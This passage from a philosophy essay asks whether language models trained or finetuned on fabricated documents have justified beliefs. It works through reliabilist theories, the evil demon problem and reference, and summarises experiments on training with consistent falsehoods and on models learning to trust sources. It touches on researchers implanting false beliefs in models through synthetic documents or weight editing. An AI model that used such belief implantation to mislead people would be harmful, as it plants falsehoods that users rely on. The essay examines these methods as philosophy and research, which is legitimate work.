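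This may not allow reliabilists to agree that a deceived model is as justified as an undeceived one, because Goldman also required the beliefs going into the process to be justified. A document is not one of the model's beliefs, so it is unclear how this requirement applies to training. If documents are more like the light that reaches Smith's eyes, then training resembles perception. Goldman's theory would then require training to yield mostly true beliefs even when its inputs are bad, and the model trained on the mostly false corpus would fail that requirement.

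Goldman describes a weaker kind of justification that ignores bad inputs. Someone who reasons well from a mixture of justified and unjustified beliefs has done as well as could be expected given those beliefs, and Goldman calls the view that this is enough for justification "Terminal-Phase Reliabilism". When the 450°F model calculates a bakery's maintenance budget from the temperature it believes, its conclusion could be justified in this sense, even if its belief about the temperature is not. But Goldman thinks this kind of justification is less closely related to knowledge, which requires the belief's whole history to be sound.

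The history of a model's belief is also hard to divide into what happens inside the thinker and what happens outside. Goldman decided, "with some hesitation", to count only events within the thinker's nervous system, because justification seems to depend on how well someone deals with the stimulation that reaches them. But during training, a separate program run by developers adjusts a language model's weights. If that makes training external, the model's beliefs resemble one that Goldman imagines a brain surgeon producing directly in a patient, which he considers plainly unjustified. The comparison would apply to the 990 true beliefs as much as to the ten false ones. So a reliabilist who thinks that models have any justified beliefs about the world probably has to count training as part of the process, which makes it harder to explain why the developers' choice of documents shouldn't count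 too.

### Whether the writers belong to the process

In *Relying on Others* (2010), Sanford Goldberg defends a similar extension for people who learn from what others tell them. Orthodox reliabilists, as Goldberg describes them, count only processes in the believer's own mind. He argues that when a hearer accepts testimony, the process that produces the belief also includes the speaker's testimony and the thinking behind it. Gerken (2012) discusses the book in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*.

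Goldberg compares two hearers who each acquire a true belief, one from a competent and sincere speaker and the other from a speaker who is trying to mislead but accidentally tells the truth. Goldberg concludes that the second hearer doesn't know, because the extended process is unreliable and the belief is therefore unjustified. Orthodox reliabilists can agree that the second hearer doesn't know, but explain this as bad luck of the kind found in Gettier's cases and hold that both hearers are equally justified.

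Suppose, in a parallel case, that researchers invent Indonesia's withdrawal and train a model on the Indonesia documents, unaware that Indonesia really did withdraw that week. If the process includes the researchers, the model's true belief is unjustified. If it doesn't, and learning from text is mostly reliable, the belief is justified but true only by luck.

Goldberg argues mainly by analogy with memory. Remembering yields truths only if the original belief was true, which he sums up as "garbage in, garbage out", so we trace a remembered belief back to the process that first produced it. He thinks we should do the same for any process whose reliability depends on that of its inputs, provided those inputs come from cognitive processes that are themselves more or less reliable. Training on human writing fits this description well. Training on synthetic documents also fits if a language model's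 drafting counts as a cognitive process, and in any case people wrote the brief for those documents.

Gerken objects that the description is too broad because it also covers perception, which Goldberg doesn't want to treat like testimony. Perceptual beliefs may be based on perceptual representations, which are also outputs of more or less reliable cognitive processes. Gerken also notes that testimony differs from memory. When someone remembers a belief they formed badly, the bad process was their own, whereas a deceived hearer may have done nothing wrong. Similarly, the researchers' decision to invent a withdrawal isn't the model's own process. But this objection is weaker for models, because no part of the training procedure is obviously the model's own.

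The analogy with testimony is also imperfect. According to Goldberg's *Testimonial reliance* (2022), accepting testimony often involves a kind of reliance on the speaker that individualist theories can't represent. A hearer can rely on a speaker by taking their word for something, which a model in training doesn't do. So if the people who wrote its training text are part of the belief-forming process, it is because of how much they determine what the model believes.

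Counting the writers as part of the process also makes the new evil demon problem worse. Gerken discusses a case from Frederick Schmitt in which a doctor appears to test you thoroughly for strep throat and tells you that you certainly have it, but is only guessing. Schmitt thinks your belief is as justified as it would be after a real test. Gerken points out that an orthodox reliabilist can agree, since what doctors say about medical matters is generally reliable. Goldberg has to disagree. Likewise, a reliabilist who traces each belief back to its writers would normally count only the undeceived copy in the same-weights pair as justified.

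The extension also doesn't solve the generality problem, which Goldberg sets aside, because the extended process still belongs to many types. The researchers who invented the withdrawal were writing false briefs, but they were also supplying training documents and helping to build a model that is right 99% of the time.

Madison distinguishes the question of which process has to be reliable from the questions of when and where. Counting the model's answers over one year instead of ten could change the 99% figure, since some answers will go out of date. Reliabilists who amend the theory to accommodate demon victims are mainly concerned with where the process has to be reliable. Whatever they decide, it matters whether training tends towards the truth when the text mixes truths and falsehoods. If it does, a model could be fairly reliable even when trained on a bad corpus.

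### Whether training favours correct answers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this with mathematics. The main experiments used small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters. Krestnikov trained them from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice in the same format, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

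In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. The expression 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15, but the wrong solution might give 2x + 11 because of a slip in the last step. In the other version, one false rule applied to every problem of a given type, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, which would give 2x + 5 here.

The obvious test would be to check whether a model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one, but this is misleading when errors can take many forms. Suppose a model has no preference and only reproduces the frequencies in the corpus, giving the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and dividing the other 0.5 equally among ten possible errors. The correct answer then beats any one error by 0.5 to 0.05. Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced and calculated

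share = *P*(correct) ÷ [*P*(correct) + sum of *P*(each possible wrong answer)].

A model with no preference scores 50%, however many forms the errors take.

For the model with 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 59.0% against random errors. (It would have been 77.6% if compared only with the wrong answer that was actually in the corpus.) Against the consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%. The wrong solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability, so this result doesn't mean that the model slightly preferred the false rule. On problems where the lengths matched, the share was 49.3%.

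On this corpus, the smaller models did not prefer correct answers over random errors, though on a second corpus the preference appeared in models with 12 million parameters or more. The measure is harder to interpret for the smallest models, which give some probability to wrong answers they have never seen. When the errors followed a consistent rule, models of all sizes showed no preference for the correct answer on either corpus. Models favoured the false answer in 72% of comparisons when consistent errors made up 60% of the solutions instead of half, and in 90% when they made up 80%.

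The exception was a consistent rule that added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. Against this rule, the correct answer's share was 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter models and higher in the smaller ones. Consistency alone therefore doesn't determine whether a false rule survives training, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the exception.

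Krestnikov also trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on new problems. The correct answer's share was between 54% and 57% against random errors, and between 49% and 51% against a consistent rule. In a further condition, the wrong answer was off by one of ten fixed amounts, and a visible digit in the problem determined which, so a model could learn to predict the error. This reduced the correct answer's share to between 43% and 45%. The models may just have become less confident of the correct answer without coming to prefer the false system, since they still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong answer corresponding to the digit.

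Krestnikov began with the idea that training favours truth because true systems are easier to compress than a collection of unrelated errors. Two experiments designed to show this did not, and Krestnikov now treats compression only as a motivation for the work. The results do support the claim that, in these settings, training did not generally filter out consistent falsehood. Krestnikov found the same with Wikipedia text in which names had been consistently swapped, but makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger. Mathematics also differs from diplomacy because a model could in principle work out which solution is right, but could not calculate whether Indonesia withdrew an application.

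Still, the results make it harder for a reliabilist to argue that training is reliable regardless of the text it uses. They also give a reliabilist some reason to treat talkie's corpus differently from a fabricated one. Honest authors' scattered mistakes are more like Krestnikov's random errors, which training partly filtered out, while documents written to a single brief are more like the errors that followed a consistent rule.

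### Learning which sources are reliable

In an earlier study, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found that models can learn to favour some sources over others. They finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions about famous people, replacing each name with a random string. Separate lines of text defined these strings, for example by stating that "xyz" was Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, also a random string. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the answers in the training data, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, a definition with the unreliable tag might identify "abc" as Socrates when all the answers about "abc" were false of him.

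The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with the same tags, but without any questions about the new strings. Nothing in this second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. Yet in testing, the model made more use of the new definitions that had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and greater in larger models. In one test, however, the model made more use of definitions with a tag it had never seen before than of those with the reliable tag, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why.

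They also used probes to try to identify, from the model's activations, which tag had introduced a given string. The probes failed when the definitions had their standard wording. A source's record can therefore affect what a model learns without leaving an obvious trace of the source. This fits reliabilism better than access internalism. For a reliabilist, it is enough that the process responds to reliability, but an access internalist needs the model to be able to tell why one claim deserves more trust than another.

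The experiment used artificial data, and Slocum and colleagues found no such benefit from attributing fabricated documents to real institutions. The two findings are compatible, because a perfectly consistent tag is a much clearer signal than an institution's name. But even a model that had learned to recognise good sources could be deceived by anyone able to imitate them. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time instead of always, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition fitted its training questions. If the relevant process is learning from sources with a good record, then a false claim with a trusted tag comes from a reliable process, just as the patient's belief does when the doctor is guessing.

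## Versions of reliabilism that count the deceived as justified

The same process can be reliable in one world and unreliable in another, as perception is for Norma in her park and for Vicki, her deceived duplicate in the vat. Reliabilists who want to count Vicki's beliefs as justified usually still require a reliable process, but they change where it has to be reliable.

The deception in the Indonesia example is too small to test these proposals, since simple reliabilism can already count the deceived copy as justified. A test needs a same-weights pair with a far larger deception. In our world, developers train a model from scratch on a corpus that is mostly true. In another world, a demon has written the same corpus word for word, but most of it is false there. This assumes that the words mean the same in both worlds, which some philosophers would dispute. Training produces identical weights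 in both worlds, but learning from text is reliable only in ours, so simple reliabilism counts only our copy as justified.

### Normal worlds

In 1979, Goldman suggested counting only a process's reliability in environments that nobody has manipulated. Graham objects that people manipulate their environments all the time, and that they are still justified in believing what they see after turning on the lights at night. The suggestion would be even less useful for language models, because developers select and filter the training text, so hardly any model has learned in an unmanipulated environment.

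In 1986 Goldman proposed instead that a belief is justified only if the processes that produced it are reliable in normal worlds, which are worlds where our general beliefs about the actual world are true. One such belief is that perception is a good guide to one's surroundings. Vicki's beliefs come from perception, so they can be justified even though her world is not a normal one.

For a system whose only environment is text, the relevant general beliefs are about how text gets written. Most people believe that textbooks, reference works and news reports are mostly accurate. Learning from text is reliable in worlds where that is true, so both copies of the model meet Goldman's condition, including the one the demon trained. But if people came to think that most text was unreliable, both copies would lose their justification, even though neither the models nor their training text had changed.

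Goldman abandoned the theory two years later, partly because it was unclear which general beliefs should count, and whose. John Pollock and Joseph Cruz added that these beliefs might be unjustified. Graham points out that they might also contradict one another, in which case there would be no normal worlds and no justified beliefs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory also makes it trivial that the beliefs that define normality are justified, when whether they are justified is a serious question.

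Goldman also credits Cohen with a counterexample in which clairvoyance waves carry information as light does here, and the inhabitants of that world use them to detect what is around them. Their beliefs seem justified, but clairvoyance is not reliable in normal worlds. A similar case with text would be a world where horoscopes accurately predict events. A model trained on them there would usually be right, yet normal-worlds reliabilism would count its predictions as unjustified.

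The theory's appeal to normal worlds does not change the verdict on the 450°F model. Learning from text is reliable both in our world and in normal ones, while learning from documents that researchers wrote to implant a falsehood is unreliable in both. The deception of Vicki is clearly part of her circumstances, so we can imagine the same perceptual process without it. The deception of a model can be described as part of its circumstances or as part of the process that formed its beliefs, and moving to normal worlds removes the deception only if it is part of the circumstances.

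### Apt and adroit justification

Sosa (1991), in *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*, makes justification relative to an environment. He defines an intellectual virtue as a disposition to believe correctly about a certain field, under certain conditions, in a certain environment. A person with good eyes can tell the shapes of nearby objects in good light on the surface of the Earth, and still has this disposition relative to the Earth after being moved elsewhere. Vicki's beliefs are therefore justified relative to our environment but not relative to the demon's.

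Sosa later gave the two kinds of justification names, which Graham defines as follows:

- A belief is *apt-justified* in a world if and only if it comes from intellectual virtues that would produce a high ratio of true beliefs in that same world.
- A belief is *adroit-justified* in a world if and only if it comes from intellectual virtues that would produce a high ratio of true beliefs in our actual world.

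Vicki's beliefs are adroit but not apt. (Since 2007 Sosa has used "apt" differently, for a belief that is true because it is adroit.) The demon-trained copy's beliefs are also adroit but not apt, if the copy has an intellectual virtue at all. That virtue's field might be well-documented public facts, its conditions agreement among many sources, and its environment text whose writers mostly try to be accurate.

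Some ways of giving a model a claim involve no virtue. Sosa imagines demons who throw dice to decide which beliefs to implant in a victim and who, by coincidence, give him exactly the beliefs of a normal person. The beliefs may be coherent, but the victim might believe there is a lump of coal in front of him while having the visual experience of a snowball. Sosa concludes that something is wrong inside this victim that isn't wrong with an ordinary victim of deception. Mechanistic editing, which writes a claim directly into a model's weights, seems closer to the dice case than to ordinary deception. A model that learns the same claim from false documents at least acquires it in its usual way.

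According to the Internet Encyclopedia, Goldman objected that ordinary people don't evaluate beliefs relative to different circumstances like this. Graham objects that "our actual world" refers to whichever world the speaker is in. If Vicki said that her perceptual beliefs were justified, she would be wrong, because perception is unreliable in her actual world. Similarly, if both copies of the model wrote "My beliefs are justified", the sentence could be true when our copy wrote it and false when the demon-trained copy did, even if it was about the kind of justification that both are supposed to have.

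Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, adds that the demon could look at our world and truly say that our perceptual beliefs are unjustified. Beddor also suggests replying that we may have no clear intuitions about whether a remark would be true in such a distant world.

Graham's other case is harder to answer. Sosa could say that the clairvoyants' beliefs are apt, though not adroit, but this reply doesn't cover a clairvoyant who is put in a vat and fed false signals. Its beliefs are neither apt nor adroit, yet they seem as justified as Vicki's. The equivalent case for a language model would be an exact copy of the horoscope-trained model in a world where a demon writes the horoscopes.

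### Indexical reliabilism

In 2002 Juan Comesaña tried to get both verdicts on Vicki from a single sense of "justified". On his theory, indexical reliabilism, a belief is justified if and only if a process that is actually reliable produced it. The word "actually" can refer to different worlds. In "If Max ate less, he would be thinner than he actually is", it refers to our world. In "If Max ate less, he would actually enjoy himself more", it refers to the imagined world where he eats less. So "Vicki's beliefs are justified" could be true when "actually" refers to our world and false when it refers to hers. Comesaña compared this with "here", which can refer to different places without changing its sense.

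Ball and Blome-Tillmann, in *Indexical Reliabilism and the New Evil Demon*, argue that the theory of meaning Comesaña relies on cannot supply these two readings. That theory, which comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, separates the world in which someone speaks from the world in which we check whether the resulting claim is true. For the sentence "Vicki's beliefs come from a process that is actually reliable", this gives four results:

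| | Checked in our world | Checked in Vicki's world |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken in our world | True | True |
| Spoken in Vicki's world | False | False |

Comesaña identified the reading that favours Vicki with the top row, and the reading that counts against her with the diagonal from top left to bottom right. But the row and the diagonal share the top-left cell, so both readings are true in our world, and Comesaña needs one of them to be false. The same is true of any sentence, because the diagonal always agrees with the row in the speaker's own world. Giving "actually" two senses would still produce two readings, but "justified" would then have two senses as well, which Comesaña hoped to avoid.

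Ball and Blome-Tillmann also use Mr Anderson, a character from the film *The Matrix*, who escapes from a vat and considers the beliefs he had inside it. Those beliefs seem to have been as justified as his present ones, but he formed them in the world he still lives in, so Comesaña cannot explain their justification by referring to a different world. Comesaña could require the process to be reliable "here and now" as well. The escaped Mr Anderson could then truly say that his old beliefs were justified, since his senses are reliable where he is now. But if he had said in the vat that his beliefs were justified, he would have been wrong, which seems the wrong result to anyone who shares the original intuition about Vicki.

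*A Challenge for Indexical Reliabilism* (Ask Zaar, 2023) defends the theory against some of its critics but finds that it still lacks an essential part, a linguistic mechanism behind "actually reliable". Until someone identifies one, nothing prevents the theory from collapsing into the view that there are two concepts of justification.

Mr Anderson's case is the relevant one for real language models, since they all exist in our world. Suppose developers correct the 450°F model, and it then looks back on its old answers as he does on his old beliefs. It formed those answers in the same world that "actually" refers to. Apt and adroit justification therefore coincide, both readings of indexical reliabilism agree, and neither theory improves on simple reliabilism's verdict.

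Relativising to our world can even count against the copy that was not deceived. In the original Indonesia pair, the deceived copy is the one in our world, because Indonesia did join BRICS. Suppose the relevant process is learning from those particular documents, which are fabricated here and accurate in the other world. Then neither copy's belief is adroit, even the one formed from accurate documents, because the process is judged by how it performs in our world.

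### Proper function

Tyler Burge replaced normal worlds with normal circumstances, the ones that explain how perceptual states came to represent what they do. These circumstances make up only a small part of the actual world but also exist in other possible worlds. (Home-world reliabilism similarly relies on the environment that gives a thinker's thoughts their content.) A perceptual state can then support a belief anywhere if states of its type are reliable in normal circumstances. This covers Vicki and the clairvoyants, including the one in the vat.

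Graham accepts these verdicts but asks why reliability in one place should justify a belief in another. You can buy coffee with Scottish banknotes in Glasgow, but not in a New Jersey café. Graham's answer depends on etiological functions, which are effects that explain why a thing exists. Hearts exist because past hearts pumped blood, not because they made a noise, so pumping blood is a heart's function even if it is too malformed to do it. A thing's normal conditions are those in which it acquired its function, and it functions normally when it works as it did then.

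Graham uses this to distinguish several grades of warrant, a word Graham treats as interchangeable with "justification". The first two matter here:

- A belief has grade-one warrant if it comes from the normal functioning of a system that has the function of reliably forming true beliefs.
- It has grade-two warrant if, in addition, the system is in its normal conditions.

Vicki's beliefs have only the first grade. Graham compares her to a car on a garage lift, which may be working perfectly without going anywhere. He argues that the banknote objection doesn't apply because normal functioning is defined by past success in reaching the truth. So Vicki meets a standard concerned with truth where she is, not just in other circumstances. Graham notes that the first grade is close to what Michael Bergmann calls justification. Madison counts Bergmann among the externalists who concluded from demon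 cases that reliability isn't necessary for justification.

If a system's normal conditions are those in which it acquired its function, a language model's normal conditions are those of its training, and it matters a great deal when the deception began. A model that learned from mostly accurate text before researchers finetuned it on falsehoods is outside its normal conditions, like someone moved from a park to a vat. Talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, is also outside its normal conditions when a user asks who governs Germany today, although nobody tried to deceive it.

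The demon-trained copy, by contrast, never learned from accurate text. Beddor raises the same problem with a human victim, Renée, whose ancestors also lived in a demon's world. Their vision never tracked their surroundings, so it could not have acquired the function of tracking them, and Renée's perceptual beliefs would be unjustified. Beddor wonders whether this is any easier to accept than denying that demon victims have justified beliefs at all. Graham accepts it, holding that experiences that are unreliable in their normal circumstances justify no beliefs in any circumstances. A theory meant to count the deceived as justified therefore treats two models with identical weights differently when one of them was trained on the demon's corpus.

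### What a language model is for

All of this assumes that a model can have the function of reaching the truth. There are at least three candidates for its function.

One possible function is predicting text. Pretraining adjusts a model's weights, and the adjustments stay because they improve its predictions. Graham counts trial-and-error learning among the processes that can create functions, and pretraining may be similar enough, though it repeatedly adjusts one set of numbers instead of choosing among rivals. If prediction is the function, then accuracy about the world is a side effect, like the sound of a heart. Krestnikov's results fit this, since the models generally learned a consistent false rule as readily as the correct one. On this view, no belief from pretraining would have even grade-one warrant. Burge gives the similar example of a rabbit whose sense of danger may usually be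 mistaken and still help keep it alive, but he denies that this usefulness gives a belief epistemic warrant.

Another possible function is answering truly. Developers often train models further on questions with known answers and prefer versions that do well on factual tests. When they do, past true answers help explain why the model has its present dispositions, so answering truly could be among its functions. But this depends on what the training rewarded. If graders reward whatever looks right to them, the function may only be to satisfy graders. In the demon's world, graders who check answers against the demon's books would reward falsehoods.

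The third candidate arises when researchers deliberately implant a falsehood. The 450°F model is disposed to give that temperature because researchers wanted it to treat a false claim as true. On an etiological account, the disposition's function may be to make the model treat that claim as true, and it fulfils this function whenever the model gives the wrong temperature. Graham allows that some perceptual states might even have misrepresentation as a function. Such a disposition can work as it should without meeting any standard concerned with truth, so the belief lacks even grade-one warrant.

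Normal-worlds reliabilism instead counts the model's beliefs as justified if the relevant process is learning from text, because that process usually yields true beliefs in normal worlds. Only reliability in those worlds matters, so the researchers' reason for choosing these documents is irrelevant. On a proper-function view, that reason can be decisive because it may determine what the model's disposition is for.

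A defender of the 450°F model could reply that the function belongs to its general capacity to learn from text, not to the particular disposition. A liar exploits a hearer's ability to understand speech without changing what that ability is for, and the hearer's belief can still have grade-one warrant. This is a good reply if the model has such a capacity of its own. But the researchers do more than supply false documents, as a liar supplies false statements. They also run the procedure that changes the weights, in order to implant the claim.

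Another reply draws on Graham's discussion of implanted devices. Keith Lehrer imagined an implant that gives a person accurate beliefs about the temperature. Graham holds that, whatever the designer intended, these beliefs lack warrant if the person did not acquire the implant in a way that creates functions for that person. By the same reasoning, the researchers' purpose need not be a function of the model. But this reasoning also applies to the developers' intention that the model give true answers.

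Defenders of proper function have to treat the makers' intentions consistently. If those intentions help determine function, the demon-trained copy might have the function of answering truly, provided that its developers were honest and the demon had deceived them too, since even a prototype that has never worked can have a function. But an implanted falsehood would then have the function of misleading the model. If intentions don't count, defenders have to find the model's function in what its training rewarded, and for pretraining that seems to be prediction.

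### Reliability as a disposition

Baysan (2017), in *A New Response to the New Evil Demon Problem*, argues that reliabilists need none of these amendments. Reliability is a disposition, like fragility, and a thing can have a disposition without ever showing it. A vase is still fragile if a sorcerer casts a protective spell every time someone strikes it. Lily, an honest person, is still reliable if a villain takes control of her mind and makes her lie whenever she speaks. Perception could likewise be reliable in the demon's world without ever producing a true belief, because the demon prevents it from showing its reliability. Even simple reliabilism would then count Vicki as justified.

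Madison asks what this reliability could consist in. It can't be a good track record, since the demon makes the victims' beliefs false. It might be perception's tendency to succeed in other circumstances, but we can imagine a demon who deceives the victims in every possible world they inhabit. Madison doubts that a process is reliable if it cannot possibly produce a true belief, and compares it to a vase that God has promised never to let break, which Madison thinks is no longer fragile.

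Some people will feel that the vase is still fragile because its internal structure hasn't changed, but Madison replies that reliability is different, since two thinkers can be exactly alike inside and use the same processes yet differ in reliability because their surroundings differ. Baysan defines reliability as a tendency to produce true beliefs in the right circumstances, which presumably exclude deceiving demons. According to Madison, this brings back the special set of worlds that Baysan wanted to avoid. Madison adds that simple reliabilism easily explains why justification is worth having, because it holds that justified beliefs are more likely to be true. Baysan's version loses this explanation, since it allows beliefs to be fully justified and always false.

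Madison's criticism is even more persuasive when applied to language models. Krestnikov's experiments suggest that training is mostly disposed to reproduce whatever is consistent in the text, and a demon could easily write a consistent corpus. A photocopier reproduces accurate and inaccurate documents alike, and nobody would say that an inaccurate original prevents it from showing a disposition to produce accurate documents. Baysan would have to explain why accurate text is the right circumstance for a model. The obvious answers are that such text is normal or that the purpose of training is to learn truths, but both come from theories Baysan considers redundant.

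### Sparing only some of the victim's beliefs

Other reliabilists accept much of what their critics find implausible. In *Should Reliabilists Be Worried About Demon Worlds?*, Lyons (2012) divides the demon victim's beliefs into three groups: those that are justified even in the demon's world, those that are unjustified but have a lesser positive status, and those, mainly perceptual, that are simply unjustified. Lyons thinks that on reflection the beliefs in the third group don't even seem justified, and challenges internalists to explain why they are unjustified.

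Beddor explains the lesser status in terms of Goldman's conditional reliability. If Vicki believes that she is drinking coffee and that birds are chirping, and infers that both are true, her inference is conditionally reliable even though both premises are false. Beddor doubts that this is enough, because conditional reliability does not apply to basic perceptual beliefs, which are central to the original intuition. It may also be a very minor merit. In Beddor's example, Ken believes that the moon is made of cheese and that techno is the highest form of art. If he combines the two into a single belief, that belief is just as absurd, even though the inference is good.

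Whether a model's claims resemble the beliefs that Lyons counts as justified depends on how the model reached them. Those beliefs presumably include simple arithmetic, which would not be affected by a demon who deceives people only about their surroundings. A sum that a model works out correctly might also count as justified, unless the model's corpus also taught it false rules. The 450°F model's estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget could have the lesser status.

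But a claim learned directly in training, such as the one about BRICS, seems closer to perception, because the model did not infer it from anything it already believed. People who learn from a text may first believe that it makes a claim and then infer that the claim is true, and a model that finds a report in a web search and decides to trust it may do the same. During training, however, the weights change without the model first forming a belief about what the document claims. On Lyons's view, most of what the demon-trained copy treats as true about its surroundings is therefore probably unjustified.

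This conclusion is easier to accept for a model than for a person. Vicki seems justified largely because trees appear to be right in front of her, and it is unclear whether anything appears to a language model in that way. The intuition that the model is justified is therefore weaker, so Lyons has less to explain away, and reliabilists who try to accommodate the intuition have less reason to amend their theory.

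The table shows what each theory implies about the two kinds of pair, assuming that the process behind the first pair is learning from text and leaving aside defeaters, such as what the 450°F model had already learned about baking.

| Theory | Copies of one model, trained on text that is true in our world and false in the demon's | Models finetuned on 350°F and 450°F in our world |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reliabilism | Only our copy is justified | Both are if the process is learning from text; only the 350°F model is if it is learning from the finetuning documents |
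| Normal worlds | Both can be justified | Same as simple reliabilism |
| Apt and adroit justification | Both are adroit; only our copy is apt | Same as simple reliabilism, since apt and adroit coincide |
| Indexical reliabilism | Both are justified if "actually" refers to our world; only our copy is if it refers to each copy's own world | Same as simple reliabilism |
| Proper function, if the function is predicting text | Neither is justified | Neither is justified |
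| Proper function, if training rewarded true answers | Only our copy is justified | Both have grade-one warrant if the function belongs to learning in general |
| Proper function, if the makers' purpose decides | Both may have grade-one warrant if their developers were honest; only our copy does if the demon counts as a maker | Only the 350°F model is justified, provided that its makers meant to inform it |
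| Reliability as a disposition | Both are justified if learning from text is disposed towards truth | Same as simple reliabilism |
| Lyons's view | Only our copy is justified in claims taken directly from text | Same as simple reliabilism, though inferences from 450°F may have a lesser status |

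## What a model trained on systematically false text refers to

Comparing our copy of a model with one that a demon trained assumes that the same words mean the same thing in both worlds. Some philosophers would reject this because they think that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. On this view, someone deceived from birth would not share our thoughts, so the duplicate in the demon argument could not exist, and reliabilists would not have to explain why it seems justified.

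### Water, vats and interpreters

This objection relies on content externalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) describes as the view that the environment partly determines the content of a thought. Hilary Putnam's example is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a different chemical that seems exactly the same as H2O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both say "Water is wet". People on Earth are talking about H2O and people on Twin Earth about XYZ, because those are the liquids they have dealt with, even though neither group could tell the two apart.

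In 1981 Putnam applied the same reasoning to a brain that has always been in a vat. Altschul (2011), in *Reliabilism and Brains in Vats*, uses this reasoning to defend reliabilism. The brain thinks "There is a red cube before me", but it has never had contact with cubes or red things, so its thought can't be about them. Altschul takes from Putnam three things the thought could be about instead: red cubes "in the image", the electrical impulses that cause the experience, or the part of the computer program responsible for it. All three are present whenever the brain has the experience, so on any of these readings the thought is true and the brain is a reliable believer. If the thought refers to nothing, it is hard to say what the brain believes, let alone whether it is justified.

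Donald Davidson reached a similar conclusion by asking how we interpret one another. If a stranger accepts a sentence whenever it rains, we take the sentence to mean that it is raining. Davidson held that a speaker means only what a fully informed interpreter could work out in this way, and that the interpreter has to take a speaker's most basic beliefs to be about whatever usually causes them. He concluded that most of a speaker's beliefs must be true, although any particular one can be false.

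An internalist might reply that everything still seems the same to Vicki and Norma. Howell (2014), in *Epistemic internalism and perceptual content*, points out that "seems the same" is ambiguous. It could mean that their experiences feel the same or that their experiences represent the world the same way. The deception guarantees only that the experiences feel the same, but beliefs about the world get their justification from what experiences represent. Howell argues that internalists therefore have to hold that how an experience feels determines what it represents, and that this creates further problems for them about perception.

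Two copies of a language model have the same weights and activations, whether or not they feel anything. A mentalist who claims that they also share beliefs, whatever worlds they are in, has to say that this internal structure determines what the beliefs are about. Some researchers hold a view of this kind, on which meaning consists in how concepts relate to one another.

The original Indonesia pair doesn't require such a strong claim. Its two worlds can have the same history until January 2025, so the words "Indonesia" and "BRICS" have the same history in both. The objection could undermine only comparisons that involve a much larger or older deception.

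### Home-world reliabilism

Majors and Sawyer, in *The epistemological argument for content externalism* (2005), used content externalism to set a condition on justification. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states their theory, a belief is justified only if the processes that produced it are reliable in the thinker's home world. The home world is the set of environments "relative to which the natures of her intentional contents are individuated", meaning the environments that settle what her thoughts are about.

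For someone with a normal past, the home world contains trees and cubes, and perception is reliable there. A home-world reliabilist can deny that someone deceived from birth is anyone's mental duplicate. But the victim presumably has some beliefs, and the theory still has to say whether they are justified. They can be justified only if she is reliably right about some subject, and the Internet Encyclopedia says it is hard to imagine what that subject would be.

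The encyclopedia also objects that the theory might not preserve the intuition behind the demon case. Suppose philosophers discovered that nothing is really coloured. Ordinary judgements about colour would be unreliable even in our home world, so the theory would count them all as unjustified. But people who had never heard of the discovery would seem as reasonable as Vicki does.

### Reference through the people who wrote the text

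A model trained only on text has never seen a cube either, but the people who wrote its text have. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that this may be enough for the model's words to refer. Their main example is Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, falsely saying that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Kurt Gödel proved that. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, because the name "Peano" traces back to Peano through the people who have used it.

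If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would be about nobody. Mandelkern and Linzen think language models are closer to Luke than to the ants, because the models take part in apparently ordinary conversation. They also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns English from a screen. It seems natural to say that Izzy can write about Peano too. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model really belongs to a community of speakers.

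Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history is not enough to determine what it refers to. Every chain that leads from "water" back to H2O also leads back to oxygen, because H2O contains oxygen, yet "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. Ostertag also points out that Mandelkern and Linzen rely on the work of Saul Kripke, who held that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes this requirement central to its case that models' words do not borrow reference. Mandelkern and Linzen respond that a child can meet the requirement without thinking explicitly about reference, and that models might too.

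Other accounts of reference don't require such intentions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, observe that "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page refers to the poet even if the machine made the copy by accident. A model's words could similarly get their reference from its training text. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that a chatbot's sentences can have their ordinary meaning, and be true or false, even if the chatbot has no mind. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises the concern that reference becomes too thin if it is only a link from a word, through the training data, to an object.

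These arguments are mostly about words, and a machine can produce words without having beliefs, as a photocopier does. But if a model does have beliefs, the words it uses to express them are the best guide to what those beliefs are about.

Luke's case also weakens the objection to the demon argument. His only information about Peano is false, but it is still about Peano. A demon who lies in a language that people already use can therefore give a model false beliefs about the things those people talk about. Putnam's computer does not do this, since it only produces experiences. A model can be deceived from the start of its training and still share many of our thoughts if someone in its world has used the words to talk about the same things. If nobody has, its corpus is more like the ants' pattern, and the objection applies in full.

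### When every "France" becomes "Japan"

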